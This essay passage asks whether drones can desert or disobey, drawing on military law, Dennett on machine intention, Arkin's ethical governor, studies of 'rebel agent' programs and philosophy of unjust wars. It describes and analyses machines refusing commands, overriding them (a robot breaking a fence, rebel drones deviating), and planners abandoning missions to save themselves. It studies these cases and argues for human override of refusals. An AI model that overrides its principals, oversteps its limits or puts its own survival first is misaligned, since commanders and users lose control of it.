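These inferences rely on what courts know about people. Someone who sells a uniform and buys a one-way ticket probably plans not to return, because people seldom do both for any other reason. The Shadow drone that flew to Colorado was missing for nine days and turned up about 600 miles away. That time and distance would be evidence against a soldier, but for the drone they show only how far it could fly with no crew in control.

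### Absence without leave

Desertion adds an intention to the basic offence of absence without leave. Under Article 86 of the American code, the offence of being absent from a unit is complete as soon as the unauthorised absence begins, and the length of the absence affects only the sentence. British soldiers can commit the equivalent offence through negligence or recklessness, according to the *Armed Forces Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*. A soldier who carelessly misreads a timetable and misses the last train to barracks may therefore be absent without leave but is not a deserter.

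The American version of this offence covers only people who are absent through their own fault, so it may not fit a stray drone much better than desertion does, even though it requires no plan to stay away. A soldier on authorised leave who cannot get back through no fault of their own has committed no offence.

A drone that loses its way because of jamming is in a similar position. If bad code or a wrong setting caused the absence, the engineer or the crew made the mistake. Negligence means taking less care than one could and should, and a drone with a broken receiver cannot take more care.

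American law also has the offence of missing movement, which applies to someone who fails to travel with a ship, aircraft or unit. Neglect is enough for a conviction, but the accused must have known at least roughly when the departure was due. This offence, too, requires a person who could have known about an obligation and prepared for it.

### Disobedience, mutiny and helping the enemy

A soldier can disobey an order without leaving his post. American law punishes wilful disobedience of a superior officer, and British law also covers a soldier who is reckless about whether he is disobeying a lawful command. Desertion requires absence, but a soldier who runs away when ordered to board a troopship may commit both offences.

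Mutiny is a challenge to military authority. In Britain, it takes at least two people subject to service law who act or agree together. In the United States, a person who intends to override lawful authority commits mutiny by refusing to obey together with someone else, or by creating violence or a disturbance, even alone. Suppose one false navigation signal makes 50 drones turn back together. No drone agreed with another to resist its commander, though their behaviour may look coordinated.

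A soldier who hides in a ditch during an attack may be only a few metres from the unit. American prosecutors could charge the soldier with misbehaviour before the enemy, an offence that includes running away and wilfully failing to do one's utmost in combat. The British statute has a similar offence, misconduct on operations.

Someone who goes over to the enemy may desert by leaving and commit a separate crime by helping the other side. The *Armed Forces Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* list assisting an enemy, misconduct on operations and mutiny in separate sections from desertion. Most deserters give the enemy no help, and a soldier can pass secret plans to the enemy without leaving their unit.

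### The argument that machines cannot desert

The argument has four premises:

1. Desertion breaks a duty to serve.
2. Only someone who can owe a duty can break it.
3. Desertion also requires an intention to stay away or to avoid a dangerous or important task.
4. Present drones cannot owe duties and do not form such intentions.

Present drones therefore cannot desert. Anything that lacks either a duty or an intention cannot desert, so a critic has to show that drones have both.

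A lawyer could reach the same result from the wording of the statutes, because a drone is not a member of the armed forces or a person subject to service law. But a legislature can change that wording, and legislatures have long treated companies as persons for some purposes. The four premises matter because they also explain why a law that made drones liable for desertion would be a legal fiction.

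The first premise is sound if "duty" means a legal duty. Under the American manual, a prisoner whose dishonourable discharge has taken effect no longer counts as a member of the armed forces for the desertion and absence offences. If he escapes, he may commit a crime, but not desertion. A civilian contractor who walks away from a military base may break a contract, but he does not desert either. Whether a soldier has a moral duty to stay in an unjust war is a separate question, because she can legally be a deserter even if she was right to leave.

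### Who can owe a duty

Companies are the most obvious difficulty for the second premise. A company has no mind of its own, but it can owe a duty to deliver aircraft by a certain date and can breach that duty. However, its managers can understand the contract and decide what to do about it. A drone, unlike a company, is not made up of people. The people who understand its orders are its operators and commanders, and they already have duties of their own.

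Military dogs are a better comparison. A dog can be frightened by gunfire and run away, so it has something close to a wish to avoid danger. But armies treat this as a training or handling problem and do not prosecute the dog for desertion. Fear and flight are therefore not enough for desertion when the animal cannot understand that it is obliged to stay.

American enlistment law supports this. It treats a voluntary enlistment as valid for court-martial jurisdiction if the recruit had the capacity to understand the significance of enlisting. This capacity matters more than consent, because conscripts owe military duties they did not choose. Even a conscript can learn what the law requires and what will happen if he breaks it.

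Engineers sometimes write as though machines can have obligations. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a constraint, which makes an action impossible, from a norm, which an agent ought to follow but can violate. It defines disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm. A violation is unintentional if the agent did not know about the norm.

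Most limits on current drones are constraints in this sense. When software stops a drone at a boundary on a stored map, the drone does not weigh the boundary against its other aims. The mission order behind the boundary is a norm, but it is addressed to the crew. If the drone crosses the boundary because its navigation failed, the constraint did not work, and there is no need to assume that the drone broke a rule.

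Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues give examples of machines that violate norms. In one, a household robot with a low battery goes to its charging station when its owner, who has already had two beers, asks for another. The robot is likely to get away with it because the owner may be too drunk to notice. The paper treats this as direct disobedience. The penalty falls on the manufacturer, which receives a complaint and a claim for reimbursement.

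The example works because the paper assumes agents that are intelligent, rational, able to give reasons and accountable to an institution. Those assumptions are reasonable for designing rules for future machines, but they don't show that existing drones have these qualities. A robot vacuum cleaner also goes to its charger when its battery runs low, and we can explain this without assuming it has a view about its owner's conduct.

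### What it takes to disobey

Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing a mere failure to conform with true disobedience, which they argue requires some understanding of the instruction being violated. On this view, a jammed printer has not disobeyed the instruction to print, because it does not understand the instruction.

The same reasoning applies to obedience and praise. If a drone cannot disobey orders because it does not understand them, then it does not obey them in the full sense either, but only responds to a signal. Small Wars Journal's *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?* discusses the moral standing of robot soldiers, using a robot from the *Star Wars* films as its example. It is hard to see how a drone could earn a medal for staying at its post if nobody could blame it for leaving.

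It is less clear how much understanding disobedience requires. When an operator sends a strike command to a typical armed drone, the software checks that the message has the right format and comes from an authorised station, then carries out the command. It can reject a message with a bad security code, but it does so without understanding why the sender has authority or what the strike is for.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) lists abilities that a machine would need for deliberate non-compliance. The machine must be able to carry out commands, reason about whether to follow a particular one, and in some sense be "aware" that someone is asking it to do something. A machine that reacts directly to its input lacks this awareness. The paper separates deliberate non-compliance from malfunctions and operating errors, but most reports of runaway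 drones would not give enough evidence to tell them apart.

A drone controlled by a large language model would be a harder case. It might restate an order in different words, notice that the order conflicts with an earlier one, and explain why it had not carried it out. That would be considerable evidence of understanding, although some philosophers would say the software was only manipulating symbols. The fourth premise therefore applies to present drones and could be false for later ones.

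Understanding an order does not create a duty to follow it. A tourist may understand a sergeant's order perfectly and still owe him no military service. A drone that understood its orders would need some further basis for a duty, such as a recognised status and an ability to answer for its conduct. Nobody has yet explained convincingly what would give a machine that status.

### Research on machines that reject their task

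Two web searches found no study that directly addresses whether a machine can desert, though one may exist in a research archive they did not cover. A small literature on "rebel agents" and robots that refuse commands mostly concerns single instructions, and seldom deals with a machine that abandons its service altogether.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, comes closest to addressing machine desertion. She ranks machines on a scale from no autonomy to full autonomy and describes what disobedience could mean at each level. At the bottom, a factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor shows only "perceived disobedience", since it cannot override a command. At the top, where a machine has no human instructions to override, disobedience would mean "rejecting the mission as a whole".

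Mirsky's example of the top level is a digital farm manager that decides to grow a different crop from the one its mission allows. This resembles desertion because the machine gives up the purpose people deployed it for. But it has not left the farm, and Mirsky does not suggest it wants to avoid danger or has broken a duty of service. She also says current systems rarely disobey at the upper levels of her scale, because present technology is not capable of the deliberation this requires.

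She argues that a machine can really disobey its user even if its developers programmed it to do so, because disobedience concerns the machine's relationship with its user, not its developers. If a robot refuses a user's command, the refusal is genuine from the user's point of view, however the developers produced it.

This answer works better for household robots than for military drones. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner did not approve its software and may not know when it will refuse. But a military drone's operator belongs to the same armed force as the officials who approved its settings. If the force decided that the drone should turn back in certain conditions, then doing so is not an unauthorised absence, even if the operator did not expect it.

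The case for desertion is stronger if a manufacturer hid the setting from the force, because the drone would then leave without the force's permission. But the manufacturer would have formed the plan, and the manual treats a person who intentionally sets an "inanimate agency" in motion as the offender.

### When it makes sense to speak of a machine's intentions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes a device will work as its makers intended, so the owner of an alarm clock can predict when it will ring without knowing what is inside. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

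Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. An opponent cannot follow all of its calculations but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can be reliably and widely predicted in this way really has beliefs and desires. He allowed that even a thermostat might have them in a very minimal sense.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a stricter account by Deborah Johnson, in which a moral agent must have internal mental states, including intentions, that cause its actions. On this view, successful predictions are not enough, because a machine might behave just as if it had intentions without having any.

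The disagreement makes no difference for most stray drones. Someone who knows that a drone turns for home 30 seconds after losing its link can predict its behaviour from the design stance, and saying that it "wants to go home" adds nothing to the prediction. The intentional stance is more useful for a drone that compares many routes and takes account of enemy defences. An opponent who assumes that such a drone wants to survive may correctly guess that it will fly round a new radar.

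A strict follower of Dennett could therefore say that such a drone has a simple desire to avoid being shot down. But desertion under American law requires that the accused actually knew about the hazardous duty and left to avoid it. A soldier who walks round a minefield on the way to his post avoids danger without avoiding his duty. To count as a deserter, a drone would need to represent the task as something its commander required of it, and leave to escape that requirement.

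To intend to stay away permanently, a drone would need some representation of its unit and of a future in which it did not return. An autopilot that follows a list of waypoints has neither, even if the last waypoint is in another country.

In a 1997 essay about HAL, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Dennett also argued that moral responsibility requires higher-order intentionality. This means beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, including one's own. He found little sign of it in the chess computer Deep Blue. A soldier who deserts typically knows that his commander expects him back, and may hope that nobody will notice until he is far away. No drone known to be in service appears to have thoughts of that kind.

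### Five cases

The table applies the elements of desertion to five drones. "Authority" here means permission from the force that operates the drone.

| What the drone does | Is it absent from its task? | Does it lack authority? | Is there an intention to stay away or avoid a duty? | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts off after losing its link | Yes | Yes | No | Lost equipment |
| Returns to base as programmed | Yes | No, if the force approved the setting | No | Withdrawal under standing instructions |
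| Flies where an enemy steers it | Yes | Yes | Only the enemy has a plan | Capture or deception |
| Declines a strike but stays in the area | No | It has not left | No intention to leave | Refusal, at most |
| Turns back because its planner avoids danger | Yes | Depends on who approved the planner's settings | Disputed | A trade-off built into the software |

The drifting drone is like a soldier swept from his post by a flood. Both are absent without permission, but neither left intentionally.

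The drone that returns to base would not be deserting even if it had a mind, because a soldier who has orders to fall back when the radio fails is not absent without authority when he does so. If a crew member set the return function without permission, perhaps to save the drone from a dangerous mission, that crew member may have disobeyed an order, but the drone has only carried out the setting.

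Defection means choosing to serve the other side. A soldier lured away by the enemy's false signals has been tricked, and one taken by force is a prisoner, so neither has defected. A drone that accepts any correctly coded command has no loyalty to transfer, and a new operator can control it by having the right code.

The drone that declines a strike may have software that blocks the weapon when it detects a civilian vehicle. The drone stays in the area and still accepts other commands, so it has not deserted. A soldier who did the same might be charged with disobedience, or with misbehaviour before the enemy, unless the order was unlawful. The drone disobeyed in Arnold and colleagues' sense only if it understood the order, and a simple block on the weapon can work without that understanding.

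### A planner that turns back

The drone that avoids danger is the hardest case, because its software does compare the value of its task with the risk to the drone. This software, called a planner, scores each possible course of action and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose its designers give 10 points for completing the task, subtract 100 for losing the aircraft, and give 0 for turning back.

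If the drone still earns the 10 when the enemy shoots it down, perhaps because it has already sent its pictures home, the expected score for continuing is:

10 − (100 × risk of loss)

At a 5 percent risk, the score is 10 − 5 = 5, so the drone continues. At 10 percent it is 0, and the two choices are tied. At 12 percent it is −2, so the drone turns back. The planner therefore abandons the mission once the risk exceeds 10 percent.

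The threshold is slightly lower if losing the aircraft also means failing the task. The drone then earns the 10 only if it survives, so its expected score falls to zero when the risk of loss reaches one in eleven, about 9.1 percent. At a risk of 9.5 percent, the first version of the planner would continue and the second would turn back.

Going home may also be dangerous. If the return flight carries a 4 percent risk of loss, turning back scores −4 instead of 0. In the version where the drone keeps the 10 even if the enemy shoots it down, it now continues until the total risk of continuing reaches 14 percent.

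The designers can change this behaviour by changing the two numbers. The table assumes that turning back is safe and that the task's value still counts if the drone is lost.

| Value of the task | Cost of losing the aircraft | Risk above which the drone turns back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 percent |
| 50 | 100 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 20 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 5 | It never turns back |

In the last row, the score is positive even when loss is certain, because 10 − 5 = 5. The same planner, using the same calculation, can look timid in an expensive surveillance aircraft and reckless in a cheap attack drone because people entered different numbers.

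### Avoiding hazardous duty or following the weights?

Both descriptions of the planner are partly true. The drone turns back because the mission is dangerous and because its designers gave the aircraft a high value. The first description helps a commander predict the drone's behaviour, and the second helps an engineer see what to change.

Neither shows that the drone was trying to avoid a duty. If a commander tells a pilot to turn back whenever the risk of loss exceeds 10 percent, the pilot obeys by turning back at 12 percent. The designers have given the planner a similar instruction in numerical form. If the force approved those numbers, the drone also had authority to leave, so one element of desertion is missing regardless of its intentions.

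The case is less simple if the commander orders the mission to continue regardless of the consequences, but nobody changes the numbers and the drone turns back at 12 percent. A pilot who heard the order and turned back might be guilty of misbehaviour before the enemy or even desertion. But the drone never received the order in a form its planner could use. In the Pentagon's terms, the drone's turning back is a failure.

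Danger also means something different for a drone. A soldier on hazardous duty risks his life, so fear may tempt him to run. The 100 in the example represents money, scarce equipment or a future mission, which matter to the force. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues raise this point when they discuss machines that protect themselves by refusing a command. They ask who is entitled to damage the machine, and they would let a user override such a refusal in an emergency. A commander who overrides the planner and sacrifices the drone gives up military property, but the life of a soldier sent to near-certain death does not belong to the army.

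An enemy could exploit the planner's caution. Suppose a decoy radar makes the drone estimate the risk at 12 percent when it is really 3 percent. The drone turns back, although the mission's true expected score is 7. A commander who saw only the flight path might call the drone cowardly, but the planner calculated correctly from a risk estimate that the enemy had distorted.

Machine learning makes it harder to say that the drone is only following weights its designers chose. During training, engineers may reward a planner for completed missions and penalise it for lost aircraft, without setting a threshold themselves. The trained planner might then turn back at a 4 percent risk, far below the level the rewards imply, because its training simulations exaggerated certain threats. Nobody would have chosen that threshold, but it does not follow that the drone chose it to escape its duty, any more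 than a car with a misaligned wheel chooses to pull to the left.

A better case that a drone deserted would need evidence that it received a clear order to continue, recognized that the order came from someone entitled to give it, and left because it put its own survival above what it knew its commander required. Investigators could test this by exposing the software to the same danger with and without the order, and by checking whether it hid its departure or explained it truthfully. If the tests established that the drone intended to desert, someone would still have to show that it had a duty to stay.

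## Whether a weapon should be able to refuse an order or leave a war

Armed forces have good reasons to build drones that block some attacks or ask a commander to reconsider. They have far less reason to build drones that leave a war on their own judgement. A human deserter can sometimes justify leaving, but only because of facts about soldiers that are not true of any drone known to be in service.

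Engineers say a drone refuses an order when its software does not carry out the order and the drone stays under command. This kind of refusal is not disobedience in the full sense, because the software does not have to understand the order.

### When soldiers must refuse

Soldiers must normally obey orders, but customary law requires them to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who carries out such an order commits a crime and cannot use the order as a defence.

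In October 1956, Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim killed nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work and did not know about a new curfew. The police had orders to shoot anyone who broke it. Officers in nearby villages had similar orders but let people through. The court that convicted the killers said that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it.

States disagree about how far the duty to refuse unlawful orders extends. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, compare nine states and describe the American standard as narrow and the German one as wide. Under the American court-martial manual, obeying an order is a defence unless the accused knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. An American soldier therefore has to recognise obvious crimes but does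 not have to analyse every order as a lawyer would.

The German military manual adds three grounds for not carrying out an order: it violates human dignity, serves no official purpose, or demands something that nobody could reasonably expect of the soldier in that situation. Under German law, a soldier must disobey an order to commit a crime, but may choose whether to follow one that violates dignity or serves no official purpose. The comparison with the United States tends to obscure this difference between a duty and a permission.

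The difference affected two officers who objected to the Iraq war. Ehren Watada, an American lieutenant, refused to deploy in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal. The military judge would not let him argue this, since American courts treat the decision to send troops abroad as a political question. His court-martial ended in a mistrial, and he later left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted a German major who had refused to work on a military software project that he thought might support the same war. The court seriously doubted that the war was legal, but it based the acquittal on his constitutional right to freedom of conscience and said that soldiers owe a "thinking" obedience.

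A drone has no conscience for a court to protect. Grimal and Pollard list three reasons for refusing an order: to prevent a wrong, to follow one's conscience and to avoid harm to oneself. They suggest that only the first applies to a machine.

### How the ethical governor works

The best-known design for a weapon that can refuse comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe software that sits between the part of a drone that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It works in five steps:

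1. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements it can test, such as "the target is a military vehicle" or "the target is inside a cemetery".
2. It compares these statements with a stored list of constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Engineers write each constraint both as a logical formula and in plain text.
3. It withholds permission if the attack breaks any prohibition. It also withholds permission if nothing in the mission orders calls for the attack, so a drone that finds a lawful target outside its orders does not fire.
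4. If the attack passes, the governor searches for a weapon, aiming point and firing position that would achieve the military aim with acceptable harm to civilians. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
5. When it blocks an attack, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission. It also warns the operator about the constraint at stake.

Arkin and colleagues built a prototype of the governor and tested it in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, where its rules banned attacks, and the governor kept it from firing. A simulator can label every object correctly, but on a battlefield the governor would depend on recognition software. If that software mistook a funeral for troops gathering in an open field, the governor would allow the attack.

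The governor is one part of a larger design. The abstract quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics* also lists behaviour that respects the constraints from the start, a component that advises operators about their responsibility, and "affective functions" that respond to unethical action. These functions represent guilt as a number that rises when an attack does more harm than the software predicted. As the number rises, the drone loses the use of its weapons one group at a time. If it rose high enough, the drone would stop fighting but stay at its post.

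An operator could override the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would then receive a message to review later, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the system. Arkin described the work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in his original report, which *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes at length.

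### Intelligent disobedience and rebel agents

A guide dog will refuse its owner's command to go forward into the road if a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and some researchers want software to do the same. Mirsky sets out a five-step model developed with Peter Stone. The machine keeps a standing goal, such as the owner's safety. It interprets the current command, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether the plan fits both the command's purpose and the standing goal. If it does not, the machine suggests another plan, asks a question or, as a last resort, overrides the command.

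The third step is the hardest to apply to war. A guide robot can usually infer that its owner wants to reach the other side of the street, but a drone ordered to destroy a bridge may have no information about why the bridge matters, because commanders often keep their plans secret even from their own units.

Some of this disobedience involves taking action rather than holding back. In one of Mirsky's examples, a warehouse robot breaks through the fence around its site to carry explosives away from a fire. An armed drone that behaved the same way would cross the boundary in its mission order because its software predicted a good result. Ethical governors and most proposals for refusal avoid this danger by giving the software only the power to prevent an attack.

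Mirsky's 2025 paper argues for a research programme but reports no test. In *R-HTN* (2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo built and tested "rebel agents", programs that depart from an assigned task when it conflicts with built-in directives. In their simulation, five drones had to reach assigned places on a 20-by-20 grid while avoiding ten dangerous "red zones" that could vanish and reappear elsewhere. Obedient drones ignored the zones. When its next move would enter a zone, one kind of rebel stopped and waited for a new command, while the other looked for a way round.

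| Type of drone | Tasks completed, out of five | Entries into red zones per run |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Rebel that stops and waits | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Rebel that finds a way round | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The last row suggests that a drone can refuse part of an order and still do more of what its user wanted. But the scoring strongly favoured the rebel drones. Each drone began with 38 points and lost 20 for every step into or out of a red zone, so an obedient drone that entered and left a zone lost all its points. The perfect record on red zones is also less impressive than it looks, because the program had the exact location of every zone and checked each move in advance.

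In *Moral Rebel Agents*, the same three researchers (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) then tested five designs in 1,000 simulated emergencies. In each, a vehicle had orders to save one particular person and could also save others on the way. A rule required it to stay out of hazardous areas. A purely obedient design ignored both the rule and the other victims. A "dutiful" design avoided hazards and made a detour for someone else only if it could still reach the assigned person in time.

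When crossing a hazard took no extra time, the obedient design rescued the assigned person in every run and the dutiful one in 81 percent, so the rule prevented about one in five assigned rescues. A third design kept the rule but took any detour that raised its overall score, without checking whether it could still finish its task. It rescued the assigned person in only 51 percent of runs and saved fewer people in total than the dutiful design, 1.36 on average against 1.54.

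Engineers can build commitment to the assigned task into software as a separate check, a result useful to armed forces. A dutiful design departs from its orders only in ways that keep them achievable, so it could not abandon its mission for a better cause. Neither study tested armed drones. The closest test to combat was a game in the earlier study, in which a character sent to collect gold had to fight any monster whose square it entered. The monsters appeared at random and had no strategy. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues note that when two directives conflict, their earlier program picks one arbitrarily. Such conflicts are common in war, for example when a drone can protect a friendly patrol or a group of refugees but not both.

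### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard propose checks, which they call robot rules of engagement, for orders that pass between people and machines. One system confirms that the order is authentic. A second tests it against the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A third compares it with other treaties, military manuals and the force's own rules of engagement. A fourth then allows or refuses the order. The second and third systems keep running until the attack is over, so an order that was acceptable at launch can fail their checks later.

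A refusal can take three forms. In a passive refusal, the software reports the problem to the commander, who can repeat the order. In an active refusal, the software rejects the order at once but will still evaluate a similar one. In a preventive refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future.

The proposal takes elements from both the narrow and the wide national standards. The table applies the three approaches to four orders.

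| Order | Narrow standard (United States) | Wide standard (Germany) | Robot rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot a prisoner | Must refuse | Must refuse | Refuse |
| Make a lawful attack where local rules forbid flying | Obey | May question it as contrary to policy | Refuse |
| Make a lawful attack out of revenge | Obey | May refuse if it serves no official purpose | Refuse |
| Join a war that may be illegal | Obey | May refuse on grounds of conscience | Not covered |

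Grimal and Pollard leave human dignity out of the software's tests because nobody can quantify it, but they think a machine could tell that a commander was acting from revenge or fear. This is doubtful, because a vengeful officer and a calm one can send the same coordinates. The software would need evidence about the officer as well as the target.

For their most extreme example, an order to launch a nuclear weapon, they recommend the mildest response, a passive refusal, because states would insist that humans make the decision. They compare such a refusal to a gut feeling that gives a commander a reason to pause.

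A drone needs time and a working link to ask its commander to reconsider. A drone guiding itself over the last 500 metres may have less than 20 seconds left, which is barely enough for a person to read a warning and look at the picture again. Designers also have to choose whether a drone that has lost its link goes ahead or holds fire. Holding fire fits better with the American directive's rule to stop or ask.

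### The case for a weapon that can refuse

If the law relies on soldiers to refuse criminal orders, a force that replaces them with machines that never refuse removes a safeguard. The officers near Kafr Qasim saved lives by ignoring their orders. A drone that never refused orders would have fired on everyone outdoors after curfew.

Software may also catch honest mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, but the ship's computers recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal. Grimal and Pollard think their checks might have detected the signal and stopped the missile. It is a good example because the correct information was already on the ship and people under stress misread it.

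According to *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024), Arkin argues more broadly that a robot, unlike a human soldier, would not act from anger, fear or frustration, and that engineers could give it better sensors and program it to be more cautious about harming civilians. Arkin cites an official survey of American soldiers in Iraq that found permissive attitudes to abuse and torture. He thinks machines should be judged by whether they do better than these soldiers, not by whether they are perfect. A machine also has no career to lose, so it could refuse an order from a general as easily as one from a sergeant.

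Rulers who want to fire on their own people need soldiers who will do it. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that a ruler with fully autonomous weapons would not have to fear this kind of resistance.

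Machines that can refuse orders only partly address that worry. Other Chinese units carried out the order that Xu refused, but the leadership at least had to find them. With drones, a ruler would only have to order technicians to remove the constraint. Whoever writes the software's rules could also make it refuse the orders of an elected government. Large armies provide protection because a ruler needs the cooperation of many people, and no refusal function restores that protection. Laws that keep armed drones out of domestic policing and require many people to operate them would be a more reliable check.

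### Wrong refusals and enemy tricks

Even fairly accurate software for checking whether orders are lawful would often be wrong when it refused one. Suppose commanders give 1,000 orders to attack, of which ten are unlawful. The software catches 90 percent of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the lawful ones. It makes nine correct refusals and about 50 incorrect ones, so roughly five refusals in six are mistakes. Some of these mistakes would only waste time, but others could get people killed, for example if troops under fire were waiting for the strike.

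Commanders who see that most warnings are false may start to dismiss them all. They may also become less careful because they assume the software would flag anything illegal. Either habit could leave civilians less safe than before.

Grimal and Pollard compare their system to the software that stops an airliner from stalling when the pilot makes a mistake. The comparison also supports their critics. In 2018 and 2019, software of this general kind forced down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners because of false readings from a single sensor on each plane. The pilots correctly tried to raise the noses, but both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

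Defenders of refusal reasonably reply that a governor can only stop an action, whereas the airliners' software could start one. If a governor misses an unlawful order, the outcome is the same as without one. If it refuses only passively, a commander can correct a false alarm in seconds. This reply is much weaker for active and preventive refusals, and for drones out of contact.

An enemy who learns a drone's rules can exploit them. If it will not fire near a red cross or at anything shaped like an ambulance, soldiers can paint a red cross on an ammunition truck or build a frame around it to look like an ambulance. Human forces have the same vulnerability. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq parked two fighter jets beside the ancient temple at Ur, and American commanders left them alone. They also judged that the jets were useless there, without a runway or servicing equipment nearby, and they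 could have changed their minds. Software following a fixed rule would have held fire even if the jets had been preparing to take off. A trick that works on one drone is also likely to work on others with the same software.

The last worry is about control, because a drone that sometimes declines an attack is harder to plan around. As with suppliers' terms, the problem is smaller if commanders know the limits in advance, for example from a list of places where the drone will not fire. Commanders would have no such list for a neural network that has learned when to refuse. NSPM-11's ban on outside control would not stop the government from ordering a refusal function that it has tested itself.

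### Why following the law is hard for software

Schieman, a philosopher at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that following the laws of war is much harder for a machine than people tend to assume, though he does not rule out that a machine could do it. He describes three difficulties.

A computer command attaches one action to one condition, while a moral rule such as "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without specifying an action for any of them. The laws of war fall somewhere between, and some require action while others only allow it.

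The meaning of the laws of war may also depend on a single vague word. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. How strict the rule is depends on what counts as reasonable, which even experts find hard to define.

Finally, anyone applying the rules has to consider them together. The 1907 Hague Regulations ban killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have long read as a ban on assassination, although the regulations do not use that word. Schieman's other example comes from counter-insurgency. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles, but rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire at unmarked vehicles collecting the wounded, because insurgents also used them to recover weapons and intelligence. A soldier has to reconcile the purpose of the protection with the local rule.

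One objection is that a weapon's behaviour only has to comply with the law, and the weapon need not be following the law to do that, just as people can keep within a speed limit they have never heard of. Schieman has some sympathy with this but gives two replies. Software trained on examples of lawful attacks might learn the ban on targeting civilians or only something close to it, such as a tendency to avoid them in most conditions, and its engineers could not be sure which it had learned. The software might also fail in situations that differ from its training examples.

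The second reply is somewhat weaker now, because language models have improved greatly since he wrote, and the best can explain how a treaty applies to an unfamiliar case. But a good explanation does not guarantee good behaviour, and the first reply still stands.

Schieman's argument is stronger against autonomous weapons than against refusal, because software that chooses targets has to apply the whole law correctly, while a check on human orders is useful even if it detects only some unlawful attacks. Forces can build that check from concrete rules that computers handle well, such as those based on the coordinates of hospitals, the edge of the permitted area and the time limit. For questions that depend on words like "reasonable" or "excessive", the software should only flag a possible problem and leave the answer to a person.

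### Who can override a refusal

In their paper on non-compliant machines, Slavkovik and colleagues propose rules for when a user could override each kind of refusal, though they have not built such a machine. A user who first accepts liability for the result could override a refusal based on danger to the user, or on law or ethics, but not one that protects other people, because those people have not agreed to the risk.

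The two rules conflict when a drone refuses an unlawful strike on civilians. As a legal objection the commander could override it, but as a protection for bystanders the commander could not. The second answer is better here, since the civilians have no voice in the decision and an officer's promise to accept the blame does not help them. But every attack endangers someone, so a weapon needs a narrower rule than a household robot. An absolute block makes sense for a short list of clear cases, such as a marked hospital with no sign of military use. For everything else, the commander should be able to confirm the order after seeing the objection, and the system should keep a record. (Who is to blame for a wrong refusal is a separate matter.)

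### Walzer and McMahan on fighting in an unjust war

A soldier or drone that refuses a particular attack is still in the war. Leaving the war altogether needs a different justification, and philosophers of war hold two main views about when soldiers have one.

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), judges the decision to go to war separately from the way soldiers fight it. Political leaders bear the guilt for an unjust war. The soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other as long as they obey the rules of war. Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers. Most of them fight because their state conscripted them or because they trust it, and they seldom know enough to judge its reasons for war. Each side's soldiers also threaten the other's.

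In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan rejects the view that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill. He argues that people who defend themselves against a wrongful attack keep their right not to be killed. If a guard draws a gun on a bank robber, the robber cannot shoot the guard and plead self-defence. McMahan puts soldiers who invade a peaceful neighbour in the robber's position. They may have an excuse, such as fear of punishment or ignorance of the facts, which reduces their blame but does not make the killing right.

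McMahan accepts that the law should, for now, treat soldiers on both sides alike. No impartial court can rule on a war while it is going on, and soldiers who faced punishment merely for fighting would have less reason to surrender or spare prisoners. His claim is about what soldiers ought to do, whatever the law allows.

Walzer's defenders usually reply that ordinary soldiers cannot know whether their war is just. Governments lie, and a 19-year-old conscript has little access to the evidence. McMahan answers that uncertainty should make people more careful when they are about to kill, especially since the two sides in a war can hardly both be in the right. This argument is convincing for a volunteer with time to think but much less so for a conscript at the front, though McMahan can say that the conscript has a stronger excuse.

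Walzer holds that a soldier may fight in an unjust war without doing wrong, and that refusing to serve may be admirable but is not a duty. McMahan holds that the soldier should normally stop fighting, even though the law calls this desertion. Neither view makes desertion right in every case. A soldier who can ask for a transfer or register as a conscientious objector has a less harmful way out, and one who is guarding prisoners against a mob should not leave them unprotected. McMahan's argument also does not justify abandoning a just war, because the people the soldier was defending may die.

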